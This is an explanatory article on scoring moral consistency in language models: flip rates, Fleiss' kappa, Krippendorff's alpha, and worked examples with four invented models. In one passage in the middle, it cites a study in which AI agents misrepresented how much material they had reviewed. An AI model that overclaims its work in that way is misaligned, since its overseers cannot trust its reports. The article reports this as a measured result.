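# Flip rates, agreement coefficients and entropy as scores of moral consistency in language models

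## What a consistency score is computed from

A moral consistency score is a single number that measures how reliably a language model gives the same moral verdict when asked about the same dilemma more than once. Verdicts can vary for two reasons. Most models pick each word of a reply partly at random, so an identical question can get "permissible" in one conversation and "wrong" in the next. Rewording the question can also change the verdict, even when the moral facts stay the same. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models and found that 28 assessed consistency across similar scenarios or repeated queries.

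Researchers mostly use flip rates, agreement coefficients and entropy to score moral consistency. All three kinds of score are computed from the same table of counts, but they can rank the same models in opposite orders.

### Dilemmas and verdicts

A test needs a set of dilemmas and a fixed list of verdicts. In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023), Scherrer, Shi and colleagues built a survey called MoralChoice and gave it to 28 models. Each scenario offers two actions; in 687 scenarios one is clearly preferable (should I stop for a pedestrian?), and in 680 neither is (should I tell a white lie?). In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), van Nuenen and Sachdeva used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers who was in the wrong. The models chose among five verdicts: the narrator is at fault, the other party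 is, everyone is, no one is, or no verdict.

Each reply has to be converted into one of the listed verdicts before it can be scored. This is easy when the prompt demands the verdict in a set format. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva let the models give advice in their own words instead, they used another model to sort the replies into the five categories. As a check, two people sorted 100 of those replies, a sample weighted towards ambiguous ones, and agreed with each other on only 66.1%. Some apparent changes of verdict in such data may come from how the replies were sorted.

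Other tests examine the reasoning behind a verdict. For example, *Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) translates free-text answers into logical statements and searches them for contradictions. Flip rates, agreement coefficients and entropy, when applied to verdicts, use only the verdict's category.

### Asking again and rewording

A repeat is one of several answers by the same model to the same dilemma. The simplest way to get one is to send the same text again in a new conversation. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, asked five models for three answers to each of 100 scenarios, with reasoning mode on and off. The yes-or-no verdict varied among the three answers on zero to seven of the 100 scenarios, depending on the configuration. Some variation remained even at temperature zero, a setting that should remove randomness.

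The repeats can also be weeks apart. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that two Claude models gave the same answer 97.5% and 98.8% of the time when given identical prompts again two to four weeks later, and that a third model did so 85.6% of the time after three to fourteen days. A long gap adds another source of variation, because the company that runs a model may change the systems around it. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) asked GPT-4o about the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley from five people onto one. The share of answers in favour of pulling the lever fell from 30% to 14% in nine days, with the same prompt and model version.

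The other way to get repeated answers is to reword the question. Scherrer and colleagues used six question forms per scenario, combining three templates with two orders of the actions. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, compared answers across paraphrases, related questions on one topic, multiple-choice and open-ended formats, and translations into four languages. The more the questions differ, the less obvious it is that a changed answer is a fault. As Moore and colleagues point out, someone might oppose euthanasia morally but not legally, so two questions about it can properly get different answers.

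The kind of repeat a study uses can determine whether a model ranks as the most or the least consistent. Of the four models that van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested, GPT-4.1 was the steadiest when they asked the same question again, giving three identical verdicts on 96.1% of the dilemmas. They then moved the same instructions from the user's message to the system message, a separate field for a developer's standing instructions. This added no moral evidence, but on a sample of 100 dilemmas GPT-4.1 changed 39% of its verdicts, the most of the four, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 11%.

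### The verdict table

A model's verdict table has one row for each of $N$ dilemmas and one column for each of $k$ possible verdicts. There are $n$ repeats of each dilemma, and the cell $n_{ij}$ is the number of repeats on dilemma $i$ that gave verdict $j$. Every row adds up to $n$, and the whole table to $Nn$.

Two terms follow directly. The modal verdict on a dilemma is the most frequent verdict in its row. The base rate of a verdict is its share of all the answers in the table, which one gets by adding up its column and dividing by the total:

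$$p_j = \frac{1}{Nn}\sum_{i=1}^{N} n_{ij}.$$

Himmelreich's data on GPT-4o provide a real row, with 100 repeats per wording and four possible verdicts: yes, no, no clear answer and refusal. The original wording mentioned the trolley problem only by name and asked "Should I pull the lever?" GPT-4o answered yes 14 times and no 17 times, gave no clear answer 48 times and refused 21 times, so the modal verdict was "no clear answer". When the prompt described the scenario in full, all 100 answers were yes. Across all four wordings in the study, the modal verdict was yes, with 227 of 400 answers.

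That pooled row also makes GPT-4o look like a model that wavers, though it hardly wavered at all on two of the four wordings. To tell wavering apart from sensitivity to wording, a researcher has to keep separate counts for each wording, as Scherrer and colleagues did with their six question forms.

A base rate depends partly on which dilemmas a study collects. In the Reddit study, 55.6% of the verdicts on unaltered posts blamed the other party, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva connect this with the forum, where verdicts tend to favour the narrator.

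### Consistency, correctness and agreement with people

A verdict table has no column for the right answer, so it can't distinguish cases a model gets right every time from cases it gets wrong every time. One can add that column in fields with an answer key. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of clinical reasoning, uses its key to split the share of cases on which every attempt returns the same verdict into these two groups.

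Moral dilemmas often have no answer key. Snoswell and colleagues give the usual reason, that reasonable people may disagree about them. This is also why researchers began to study consistency. *SaGE* (2024), which proposed an early entropy-based measure, argues that consistency becomes crucial where questions lack agreed answers. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) explain in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* that if two answers cannot both be true, at least one is wrong, though the check does not reveal which. The absence of contradictions does not show that the answers are right, because a model can repeat the same mistake.

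*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind experiment in which a small model became more consistent but slightly less accurate at identifying the morals of fables. The model was trained by arguing about dilemmas from classic novels, judging its own arguments in pairs, and learning from the winners. Before this training, reversing the order of the two options changed its verdict on 14.3% of the ambiguous MoralChoice scenarios, compared with 6.6% afterwards. Its accuracy at picking the right moral for a fable from five options fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. The fable task is a modest test of moral judgment, but it does have an answer key.

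Agreement with people is a third, separate property. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) asked models to allocate a kidney between two patients, one of whom had a habit, such as heavy drinking, that may have contributed to the illness. They ran ten separate sessions per condition. Individual models were fairly steady, often giving the same answer in most sessions. But the models' default answer was to choose between the patients at random, whereas people in the original study favoured the less culpable one.

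When people disagree about a dilemma, a more consistent model can match their judgments less closely. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) put each of 1,618 real dilemmas to models as many times as people had judged it, then compared the models' share of "acceptable" verdicts with people's. On the most divisive dilemmas, even the best models often settled on a single verdict, usually "acceptable". If people split evenly on a dilemma, a model that always answers "acceptable" is perfectly consistent, but its share of "acceptable" verdicts is 50 percentage points higher than theirs.

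People are not perfectly consistent either. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 participants about the same six life-and-death dilemmas twice, about a week apart. On average, 14% of them moved from one side of a seven-point scale to the other. This figure is at best a rough comparison for a model that picks one of two verdicts.

Agreement between models and the consistency of a single model are easy to confuse, because researchers use the same formulas for both. Madur reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 but treats the five models as the raters, so the figure measures how far different models agree with one another. A consistency score for one model requires rows that hold repeats from that model alone.

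### Four invented models

The differences between scores are easier to see in a small artificial set of verdict tables than in real ones, which are messy. In this example, four models each judge 100 dilemmas ten times, with two possible verdicts.

| Model | Number of dilemmas | "Permissible", out of 10 repeats | "Wrong", out of 10 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| A | 10 | 9 | 1 |
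| B | 45 | 10 | 0 |
| B | 45 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 50 | 9 | 1 |
| C | 50 | 1 | 9 |
| D | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| D | 30 | 0 | 10 |
| D | 40 | 5 | 5 |

The base rate of "permissible" is 99% for Model A and 50% for the other three. Which model is the most consistent?

Model A is the most consistent if we count the answers that depart from the modal verdict on their dilemma. It has 10 such answers out of 1,000, while B has 50, C has 100 and D has 200. (When answers split 5 to 5, either verdict can be treated as modal, and five answers depart from it.) Counting unanimous dilemmas gives a different order, with A and B tied at 90, D at 60 and C at 0.

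C still has an advantage for someone who asks every dilemma ten times and takes the majority answer. They would get a verdict from C on all 100 dilemmas, from B on 90 and from D on 60. But D gives the same verdict every time on those 60, and anyone can identify and set aside the other 40, whereas no single answer from C can be relied on for any dilemma.

Model A's table doesn't show that its verdicts depend on the dilemma. When its 1,000 answers are shuffled at random over the 100 dilemmas, about two times in three the result is again 90 unanimous dilemmas and ten split 9 to 1. A program that ignored the question and printed "permissible" 99 times in 100 could easily produce this table. Shuffling Model B's answers removes nearly all the unanimity, because ten answers drawn from an even mixture all match only about once in 500 draws, so B's verdicts clearly depend on the dilemma. Anyone who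 takes consistency to mean giving each case its own settled verdict may well put B first and A last. But the counts aren't enough to tell whether all 100 dilemmas merit "permissible", and if they do, Model A is doing nothing wrong.

Flip rates measure how often the verdict changes between repeats, or between a repeat and a reference verdict. Agreement coefficients, chiefly Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, correct the observed agreement for what the base rates alone would produce. Entropy measures how widely the repeats on a dilemma spread over the available verdicts. Related measures, called divergences, compare the answers to different wordings.

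A researcher can compute a flip rate or an entropy for each dilemma separately and then average over the dilemmas, so a row of ten "permissible" answers gets the same value in Model A's table as in Model B's. Kappa and alpha depend on the whole table because their base rates come from all the rows, so the same unanimous row counts for less in Model A, where almost every answer is "permissible".

Relabelling the verdicts affects the two kinds of score differently. If a researcher swaps the names of the two verdicts in half of Model A's dilemmas (45 of the unanimous ones and five of the split ones), every row keeps its split, so a score averaged over rows doesn't change. But the base rate of "permissible" drops from 99% to 50%, which lowers the agreement that a coefficient attributes to chance. Nobody would swap verdicts called "permissible" and "wrong", but the options in MoralChoice are two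 actions particular to each scenario. Where neither action is clearly preferable, the choice of which one to enter in the first column is arbitrary, and a whole-table score can depend on it.

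## Flip rates: several quantities under one name

Papers use "flip rate" for at least four different quantities, and some report the complement of one of them as "agreement" or "consistency". Two of these quantities can differ tenfold on the same answers, so a reader who sees only "a flip rate of 10%" can't tell how often the verdict would change if the model were asked again.

### Four definitions

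The pairwise flip rate is the chance that two repeats on the same dilemma give different verdicts. For dilemma $i$ it is

$$d_i = 1-\frac{\sum_{j} n_{ij}(n_{ij}-1)}{n(n-1)},$$

where the fraction is the share of pairs that agree. A model's score is the average of $d_i$ over all dilemmas. Ten repeats make 45 pairs. If they split 9 to 1, the odd answer differs from each of the other nine, so the rate is 9/45, or 20%. A 5 to 5 split has 25 differing pairs, which makes 56%.

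Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, defines the flip rate this way for language models that act as judges, comparing two answers to a prompt and picking the better one or declaring a tie. Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, report the complement, observed agreement, across 4 to 15 phrasings of the same classification question. Across their eleven datasets, the small open model Qwen2.5-3B gave matching answers on 47% to 85% of pairs.

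The minority share is the share of repeats that depart from the modal verdict:

$$m_i = 1-\frac{\max_j n_{ij}}{n},$$

again averaged over dilemmas. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, calls this the flip rate. Two OpenAI models each compared the same pair of answers 50 times on each of 29 tasks, and the average was 13.6%. Hosseini and colleagues use the complement for their healthcare dilemmas, namely how often a model gives its own most common response.

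The any-flip rate is the share of dilemmas on which a model's repeated answers do not all agree. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) calls it the non-determinism rate and applies it to paraphrases of factual and mathematical questions. For the least consistent combination of model and dataset, about 47% of questions received conflicting labels across their paraphrases.

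The baseline flip rate is the share of reworded dilemmas whose verdict differs from a reference verdict on the original wording. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) gave 13 models 847 Reddit dilemmas in English and then in Chinese translation, and had most of the models reason in the dilemma's language. Depending on the model, 15.6% to 36.5% of the verdicts changed.

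Faghih and colleagues also compute a version of this rate, the mismatch rate, which compares the answer to the original wording with the majority answer over the paraphrases. For GPT-3.5 on one set of factual questions, the mismatch rate was 21.8% and the non-determinism rate 39.8%. The same paper also has a "prediction flip rate": among the questions that the model first answered correctly, the share that it gets wrong under paraphrase. This rate can't be computed for a dilemma that has no answer key.

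The invented Models A to D have no separate original wording, so they have no baseline flip rate. The other three rates can be calculated from their verdict tables.

| Model | Pairwise flip rate | Minority share | Any-flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0% | 1% | 10% |
| B | 5.6% | 5% | 10% |
| C | 20.0% | 10% | 100% |
| D | 22.2% | 20% | 40% |

The pairwise rate puts the four models in the same order as the minority share. Only the any-flip rate places C behind D.

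### Converting one rate into another

The pairwise flip rate always lies between the minority share and twice the minority share. The upper limit holds because two answers can differ only if at least one departs from the modal verdict. Model C reaches that limit because it never has more than one odd answer per dilemma. Model D stays close to the lower limit because of its even splits.

Yagubyan's 13.6% measures how often a single evaluation departs from the majority answer. The paper takes it to mean that roughly one in seven evaluations would change on a re-run, but the chance of a change depends on two answers, the original and the new one, and could be anywhere from 13.6% to 27.2%.

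*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) interprets the same kind of figure correctly. A model judged each of 774 agent runs eight times, deciding whether the agent had misrepresented how much of its material it had reviewed. All eight judgments matched for 91.1% of the runs, so the any-flip rate was 8.9%. On average, 97.7% of the judgments on a run agreed with that run's majority, and the paper concludes that a single judgment has about a 2.3% chance of differing from the majority.

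With three repeats and two possible verdicts, the any-flip rate converts exactly to the pairwise rate and the minority share. Every dilemma without a unanimous verdict splits 2 to 1, so two of its three pairs of answers differ and one of its three answers is in the minority. The pairwise rate is therefore two thirds of the any-flip rate, and the minority share is one third of it.

Results from *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) fit this pattern. A model checked three times whether an answer met a given criterion. Depending on the dataset, 7.1% to 8.1% of these triples were not unanimous, and 4.8% to 5.4% of the pairs differed. Elsewhere the paper reports a unanimous share of 96.19% and a mean "disagreement" of 1.27%. This is one third of the 3.81% of triples that were not unanimous, so "disagreement" here must mean the share of verdicts that differ from the majority. The pairwise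 rate would be twice as high, at 2.54%.

When a study collects only two answers per dilemma, the pairwise and any-flip rates are equal. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues collected two by reversing the order of two options, and *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* compares two answers to identical prompts given weeks apart.

### The number of repeats

Suppose a model gives its minority verdict 10% of the time on every dilemma, independently on each repeat. Three repeats are unanimous with probability $0.9^3 + 0.1^3 = 0.73$, so the expected any-flip rate is 27%. It rises to 65% with ten repeats and approaches 100% as repeats increase. The expected pairwise rate is 18% for any number of repeats, because each pair differs with probability $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1$.

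Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, makes the same calculation for three and eight repeats and concludes that a comparison of systems should use equal numbers of repeats or allow for the difference. The paper's data come from AI agents that handled simulated financial cases, with eight trials per case for models run locally and three for models run by an outside provider. On one task, GPT-OSS 20B and Claude Sonnet 4 each repeated its own decision in every trial on 84% of the cases, but GPT-OSS did so over eight trials and Sonnet over three. If only three of the GPT-OSS trials were counted, that model's share would stay the same or rise, so the equal scores are a better result for GPT-OSS.

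Changing the number of repeats can even reverse the ranking of two models. Over ten repeats, the any-flip rate is 100% for Model C and 40% for Model D. If a researcher kept only three of the ten repeats on each dilemma, chosen at random, the expected rates would be 30% for C and 33% for D. A sample of three usually leaves out C's one odd answer in ten, but it includes both sides of an even split five times in six. A researcher using three repeats would probably rank C as slightly steadier than D, while one using ten would rank it as far less steady.

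The minority share also depends on the number of repeats, though less. With few repeats, the modal verdict is whichever one happened to come up most often, which makes the minority share too low. A model that answers by tossing a fair coin has a minority share of 50% in the long run, but averages only 25% with three repeats and 38% with ten.

### How many dilemmas waver, and how much

Ayyagari writes the pairwise flip rate as the product of two factors, the waver fraction and the conditional intensity. The waver fraction is the share of items on which the repeats ever differ, so it is the same as the any-flip rate. The conditional intensity is the average pairwise flip rate on those items.

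In a pilot experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro compared two answers to each of 50 prompts, ten times per prompt, at temperature zero. Its verdict varied between runs on 20% of the prompts. On those prompts, two runs disagreed 32.2% of the time, which gives a disagreement rate of 6.4% across all prompts. In a second pilot with 80 prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict varied on only 7.5% of them, but two runs disagreed about 38% of the time on those, for an overall rate of 2.9%. Ayyagari argues that describing a judge's stability takes two numbers, the share of prompts on which its verdict varies and the disagreement rate on those prompts, and that combining them into one loses information.

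Models C and D have nearly equal pairwise rates, 20.0% and 22.2%, but C's answers vary a little on every dilemma (100% times 20%), while D's vary as much as possible on 40 dilemmas and not at all on the rest (40% times 56%).

Real judges can be closer to D. For GPT-4o-mini, Yagubyan found a mean minority share of 13.3% but a median of 4%. Eight of the 29 tasks had no dissenting answers in 50 trials, and eight others had a minority share above 20%. The mean therefore doesn't describe the risk on a typical question, since the risk is close to zero for many questions and close to 50% for a few.

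The waver fraction and the intensity are not comparable between studies with different numbers of repeats. Adding repeats raises the waver fraction but leaves the expected product of the two unchanged, so the intensity falls. With three repeats and no three-way splits, the intensity is two thirds for every model that wavers at all, so it cannot distinguish between those models.

### Flips against a reference verdict

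A baseline flip rate contains noise from both the new answer and the reference verdict. Suppose a model's verdicts don't depend on wording, but it gives its minority verdict at random 10% of the time. Although rewording causes no flips in this model, 18% of the reworded dilemmas will appear to flip if the reference is a single earlier answer, 12% if it is the most frequent of three earlier answers, and 10% if it is the model's true modal verdict. Khatchadourian therefore asks researchers to state how they chose the reference.

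Establishing a reliable reference answer can take many trials. Yagubyan estimated that a majority vote needed 11 trials, on average, to match the majority of all 50 trials with 95% probability. Li and colleagues took one answer per language condition at temperature zero. At that setting, the judges in Ayyagari's full study still had pairwise flip rates from 0.13% to 9.7%. Noise of that size could explain part of the 15.6% at the bottom of Li and colleagues' range, but could hardly explain the 36.5% at the top.

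Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured the noise. They took 2,939 Reddit posts from January to March 2025 and had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewrite them in eleven ways. Three of the rewrites were surface edits: removing a sentence, changing a trivial detail, or adding an irrelevant one, such as a remark about the weather. Two changed the point of view, either by retelling the quarrel in the third person or by keeping the first person and dropping the forum's jargon. The other six added persuasive cues, such as the narrator saying that everyone took their side. Two reviewers checked 100 rewrites and judged that all of them preserved the core moral conflict.

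The four models, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B, then judged each version. The reference verdict was the most frequent of three answers to the original post. The researchers excluded 40 posts on which all three answers differed. That left about 129,000 judgments of rewritten posts, of which 12.4% differed from the reference. The rate was 7.5% for surface edits, 10.8% for persuasive cues and 24.3% for a changed point of view. Retelling the story in the third person changed 27.3% of the verdicts, compared with 9.1% for adding that everyone approved of the narrator.

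Some of these flips are not faults. A persuasive cue can contain evidence. For example, a narrator who admits to having behaved this way before gives the model relevant information. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva concede that even a change of point of view can subtly alter how intentions or social distance come across.

Verdicts that blamed the other party flipped least often, at 8.9%, followed by those that blamed the narrator (29.8%), everyone (50.6%) and no one (54.0%). The order of these rates is more trustworthy than their levels, which don't fit the overall flip rate of 12.4% that the paper reports. Verdicts against the other party made up 55.6% of those on the original posts, so the weighted average of the four rates must be at least 18%.

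### Do surface edits stay within the noise?

The paper concludes that flip rates from surface edits fall largely within the models' "noise floor" of 4% to 13%, the rate at which a model's answer changes when it is given the same post again. If so, small edits would flip answers little more often than repeating the question does.

But the two figures are on different scales. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's floor is an any-flip rate, the share of posts whose three repeated answers were not all identical. A flip under rewording compares one new answer with one reference verdict. Three answers form three pairs, any of which can differ, so the floor is too high for this comparison.

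If no post splits three ways, multiplying the floor by two thirds gives a pairwise flip rate. The paper doesn't make this conversion, so the last column below is calculated from its published figures.

| Model | Flips after surface edits | Flips after a changed point of view | Published floor (any-flip, three runs) | Floor as a pairwise rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 3.9% | 2.6% |
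| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 6.2% | 4.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 9.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 13.4% | 8.9% |

Only DeepSeek's surface flip rate is below its own converted floor. GPT-4.1 and Claude exceed even the published floor, but the paper's summary obscures this by comparing the average flip rate of all four models with the range of their floors. For GPT-4.1, surface edits changed the verdict nearly three times as often as repeating the same question would. Qwen exceeds its converted floor by about one percentage point, which is too little to show whether surface edits change its verdicts more often than repetition does.

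The conversion makes the floor slightly too low when there are three-way splits, because all three pairs differ on those posts instead of two. Correcting for this wouldn't make the claim hold. The paper mentions only 40 such posts, and even if one model had split three ways on all of them, its converted floor would rise by less than half a percentage point, which wouldn't change any of the comparisons in the table.

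The choice of reference has the opposite effect. A new answer differs less often from the most frequent of three answers than from a single one, as the 12% and 18% above illustrate, so the pairwise rate if anything overstates the noise floor. Morally irrelevant edits therefore change GPT-4.1's and Claude's verdicts more often than noise alone would. The paper's main finding, that changing the point of view matters far more, gets stronger, because the flip rates for those changes are at least three times the converted floor for every model.

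### What flip rates leave out

Flip rates have plain meanings for the people who use a model, and understanding them doesn't require a theory of chance agreement. If two friends describe the same quarrel to the same chatbot in the same words, the pairwise flip rate is the chance that it gives them different verdicts. Someone who asks only once may care more about the minority share, the chance of getting an answer that the model doesn't usually give. A company that wants to know how many topics could ever produce contradictory advice would look at the any-flip rate and the number of repeats used to measure it.

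A flip rate is simple, but it ignores the direction of a change. In Li and colleagues' study, Ernie 4.5 applied a more lenient standard in Chinese, blaming the narrator on 54.9% of the English posts and 30.9% of the Chinese versions. Its flip rate was 36.5%, and because only two verdicts were possible, roughly 30% of its verdicts must have become more lenient and 6% harsher. Claude Sonnet 4 flipped on 15.6% of the posts, but it blamed the narrator about as often in Chinese (44.8%) as in English (42.7%) because its flips in the two directions nearly cancelled out.

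Flip rates also give every change of verdict the same weight. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's data, 42% of the flips after rewriting did not change whether the narrator was blamed.

For comparing models, the most important thing a flip rate leaves out is the base rate. Hejabi and colleagues warn that a model can reach high agreement by collapsing into a single label for every prompt. Model A nearly does this. Two answers drawn at random from its table differ 2.0% of the time, whether they come from the whole table or from the same dilemma. In Model B's table, two answers differ 50% of the time when drawn from the whole table, but only 5.6% when drawn from the same dilemma. The pairwise flip rate still ranks A ahead of B because it uses only the same-dilemma figures.

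## Fleiss' kappa, Krippendorff's alpha and what they correct for

Two answers to the same dilemma match 94.4% of the time in Model B's table, and two answers drawn from anywhere in the table match 50% of the time. Agreement coefficients combine the two figures. They treat the match rate for the whole table as what chance alone would produce, and measure how far the same-dilemma rate rises above it:

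$$\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}.$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement, or one minus the pairwise flip rate, and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The denominator is the most by which agreement could exceed chance. The coefficient is 1 if repeats always match, 0 if they match as often as chance predicts, and negative if they match less often. The coefficients in common use share this form and differ mainly in how they calculate $P_e$.

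### Origins in human coding

The formula comes from research in which people sort material into categories, such as newspaper articles by topic or patients by diagnosis, and researchers need to show that different coders would sort it alike. Artstein and Poesio explain in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008) why the raw percentage of matches is not enough. Two coders guessing at random agree half the time with two categories but only a third of the time with three. A common category also inflates the percentage. If 95% of the sentences in a conversation are statements and 5% are requests, two coders who assign labels at those rates without reading anything will agree on 90.5% of the sentences, so an observed agreement of 90% is worse than chance.

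Three early coefficients estimate chance agreement differently. Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein assumed in 1954 that a guessing coder would use all categories equally often. Scott proposed in 1955 that guesses would follow the coders' pooled base rates, and Cohen in 1960 gave each coder separate base rates. Artstein and Poesio compare the three on an example in which two coders agree on 70 of 100 sentences. One coder labelled 30 of the 100 as statements and the other labelled 40. The expected agreement is 50% by Bennett's method, 54.5% by Scott's and 54% by Cohen's, which makes the coefficients 0.400, 0.341 and 0.348.

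Fleiss extended the idea to any number of coders in 1971. He called his coefficient kappa, like Cohen's, but pooled the base rates as Scott had done. Many later papers confused the two kappas, and the difference matters when the answers come from a single model.

### Fleiss' kappa step by step

To calculate Fleiss' kappa for Model B, start with the share of matching pairs in each row of the verdict table. In the 90 unanimous rows, every pair matches. In each of the other ten rows, which split 5 to 5, 20 of the 45 pairs match, or 44.4%. The average over all 100 rows is the observed agreement:

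$$P_o=\frac{90\times 1+10\times 0.444}{100}=0.944.$$

The expected agreement uses only the column totals. Model B answered "permissible" 500 times in 1,000, so both base rates are 0.5. Two answers drawn independently at these rates are both "permissible" with probability 0.25 and both "wrong" with probability 0.25. In general,

$$P_e=\sum_j p_j^2,$$

which is 0.5 here. Kappa is then (0.944 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.889. Model B achieves about 89% of the agreement beyond chance that was available to it.

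| Model | Observed agreement | Expected agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.944 | 0.500 | 0.889 |
| C | 0.800 | 0.500 | 0.600 |
| D | 0.778 | 0.500 | 0.556 |

These three models have the same base rates, so kappa adds nothing to their comparison. For each of them, it equals one minus twice the pairwise flip rate. Model A's expected agreement, by contrast, is 0.9802, slightly above its observed agreement of 0.980, so its kappa is just below zero.

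### Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, writes the coefficient in terms of disagreement:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

If every disagreement counts equally and no answers are missing, the observed disagreement $D_o$ is the pairwise flip rate, $1-P_o$. The expected disagreement $D_e$ is the chance that two answers drawn from the table without replacement give different verdicts. Kappa in effect draws with replacement, so its expected agreement is slightly higher because an answer can be paired with itself.

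The two coefficients are easy to convert. With $N$ dilemmas and $n$ repeats there are $Nn$ answers, and removing the self-matches raises the expected disagreement from $1-P_e$ to

$$D_e=(1-P_e)\,\frac{Nn}{Nn-1}.$$

Putting this into the definition gives

$$\alpha=1-(1-\kappa)\,\frac{Nn-1}{Nn}.$$

Alpha therefore exceeds kappa by $(1-\kappa)/Nn$. For the invented models, with 1,000 answers each, the difference is about 0.001 for Model A and less than half that for the other three.

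The difference between alpha and Fleiss' kappa can be large on a very small table. In one of Krippendorff's worked examples, two observers sort ten items into two categories and agree on six of them. They use one category 14 times and the other six times. Alpha is 0.095, about twice the Fleiss' kappa of 0.048 for the same 20 answers. Both values are close to zero, so the choice of coefficient hardly matters even in this example.

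Alpha is preferable in practice because it can handle missing answers. A model's reply may break off before it reaches a verdict, or a server may fail to return a reply, so some dilemmas have fewer answers than others. Fleiss' original formula requires the same number of answers for every dilemma. Alpha compares every pair of answers to the same dilemma and gives each pair a weight of $1/(m-1)$, where $m$ is the number of answers to that dilemma. Each dilemma therefore counts in proportion to its number of answers rather than its number of pairs. A dilemma with only one answer is left out because it has no pairs. Krippendorff illustrates this with four observers and twelve items. Seven of the 48 possible values are missing and one of the remaining 41 is the only value for its item, so the calculation uses 40 values and gives an alpha of 0.743.

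Alpha can also weight some disagreements more heavily than others. If the categories in that example are numbers on a scale, and each disagreement is weighted by the square of the distance between the two numbers, alpha rises to 0.849.

### When one model supplies all the answers

Agreement between separate human coders suggests that the coding instructions are clear enough for someone else to reproduce the result. Ten answers from one model show only whether that model, with that prompt, reproduces its own verdicts, which researchers call intra-rater reliability. The answers must still be independent, which in practice means starting a new conversation for each repeat, because a model that can see its previous verdict may copy it.

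Repeats of an identical prompt are also exchangeable. The third answer to one dilemma shares only its position in the collection order with the third answer to another. Cohen's coefficient would compute a separate base rate for all the third answers, and its value would change if the answers to each dilemma were reordered. Fleiss' kappa and alpha would not change, since they use only the counts. *Beyond kappa* (Banerjee, 1999) connects the pooled version with the assumption that every rater has the same underlying rate of giving each answer. Repeats of the same prompt satisfy this assumption by design, though human coders may violate it.

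Reworded prompts are a harder case, because a template used for every dilemma does have an identity and may push the model towards "wrong" throughout. Suppose a model judges 100 dilemmas once under each of two templates. It answers "permissible" to both on 30 dilemmas, "wrong" to both on 30, and "permissible" under the first template but "wrong" under the second on the remaining 40. Observed agreement is 60%. Fleiss' kappa pools the answers from both templates, which gives even base rates, an expected agreement of 50% and a coefficient of 0.20. Because the flips all go in one direction, the templates' separate rates of "permissible" are 70% and 30%. Cohen's kappa uses these separate rates, which lowers expected agreement to 42% and raises the coefficient to 0.31.

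Artstein and Poesio argue that a measure of reproducibility should penalise systematic as well as random disagreement, and they recommend pooled base rates for that purpose. The same reasoning applies to a study of rewording, where the researcher is looking for templates that shift verdicts. The choice between pooled and separate base rates matters little with many raters. In an annotation study with 18 people, Artstein and Poesio found that it never changed the coefficient beyond the third decimal place.

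### Kappa for a single dilemma

A researcher might want a kappa for each dilemma, to see which ones make a model waver. This doesn't work if the base rates come from that dilemma alone. In a row with $n$ answers, let $q$ be the sum of the squared verdict shares. The expected agreement is then $q$, and the observed agreement is $(nq-1)/(n-1)$. Kappa becomes

$$\kappa=\frac{\frac{nq-1}{n-1}-q}{1-q}=-\frac{1}{n-1}.$$

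Fleiss' kappa can't show whether a single row is steady when the row's answers are compared with its own base rates, because the verdict shares cancel out. With ten repeats, kappa is −0.11 for both a 9 to 1 split and a 5 to 5 split, and a unanimous row gives zero divided by zero. Krippendorff's alpha has the same problem, since it is 0 for every split and undefined for a unanimous row.

Wei, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Ear of the Listener*, report kappa separately for each question, which avoids this problem but leaves a related one. They played nine models spoken multiple-choice questions, each in up to 28 versions that varied the language and accent, the speaker's gender and the order of the options. To measure the effect of gender on one question, they make a row for every combination of the other conditions, and the two repeats in each row are the answers to the male and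 female voices. They then pool the base rates over the rows for that question.

This kappa is high only if the answer changes with the other conditions but stays the same across voices. A model that gives the same answer to all 28 versions is as robust as possible, but its kappa is undefined because the formula gives zero divided by zero. The paper's appendix gives kappa as 1 whenever observed agreement is perfect, which doesn't follow from the formula when expected agreement is also perfect. If one of the 28 answers differs from the rest, kappa is −0.04.

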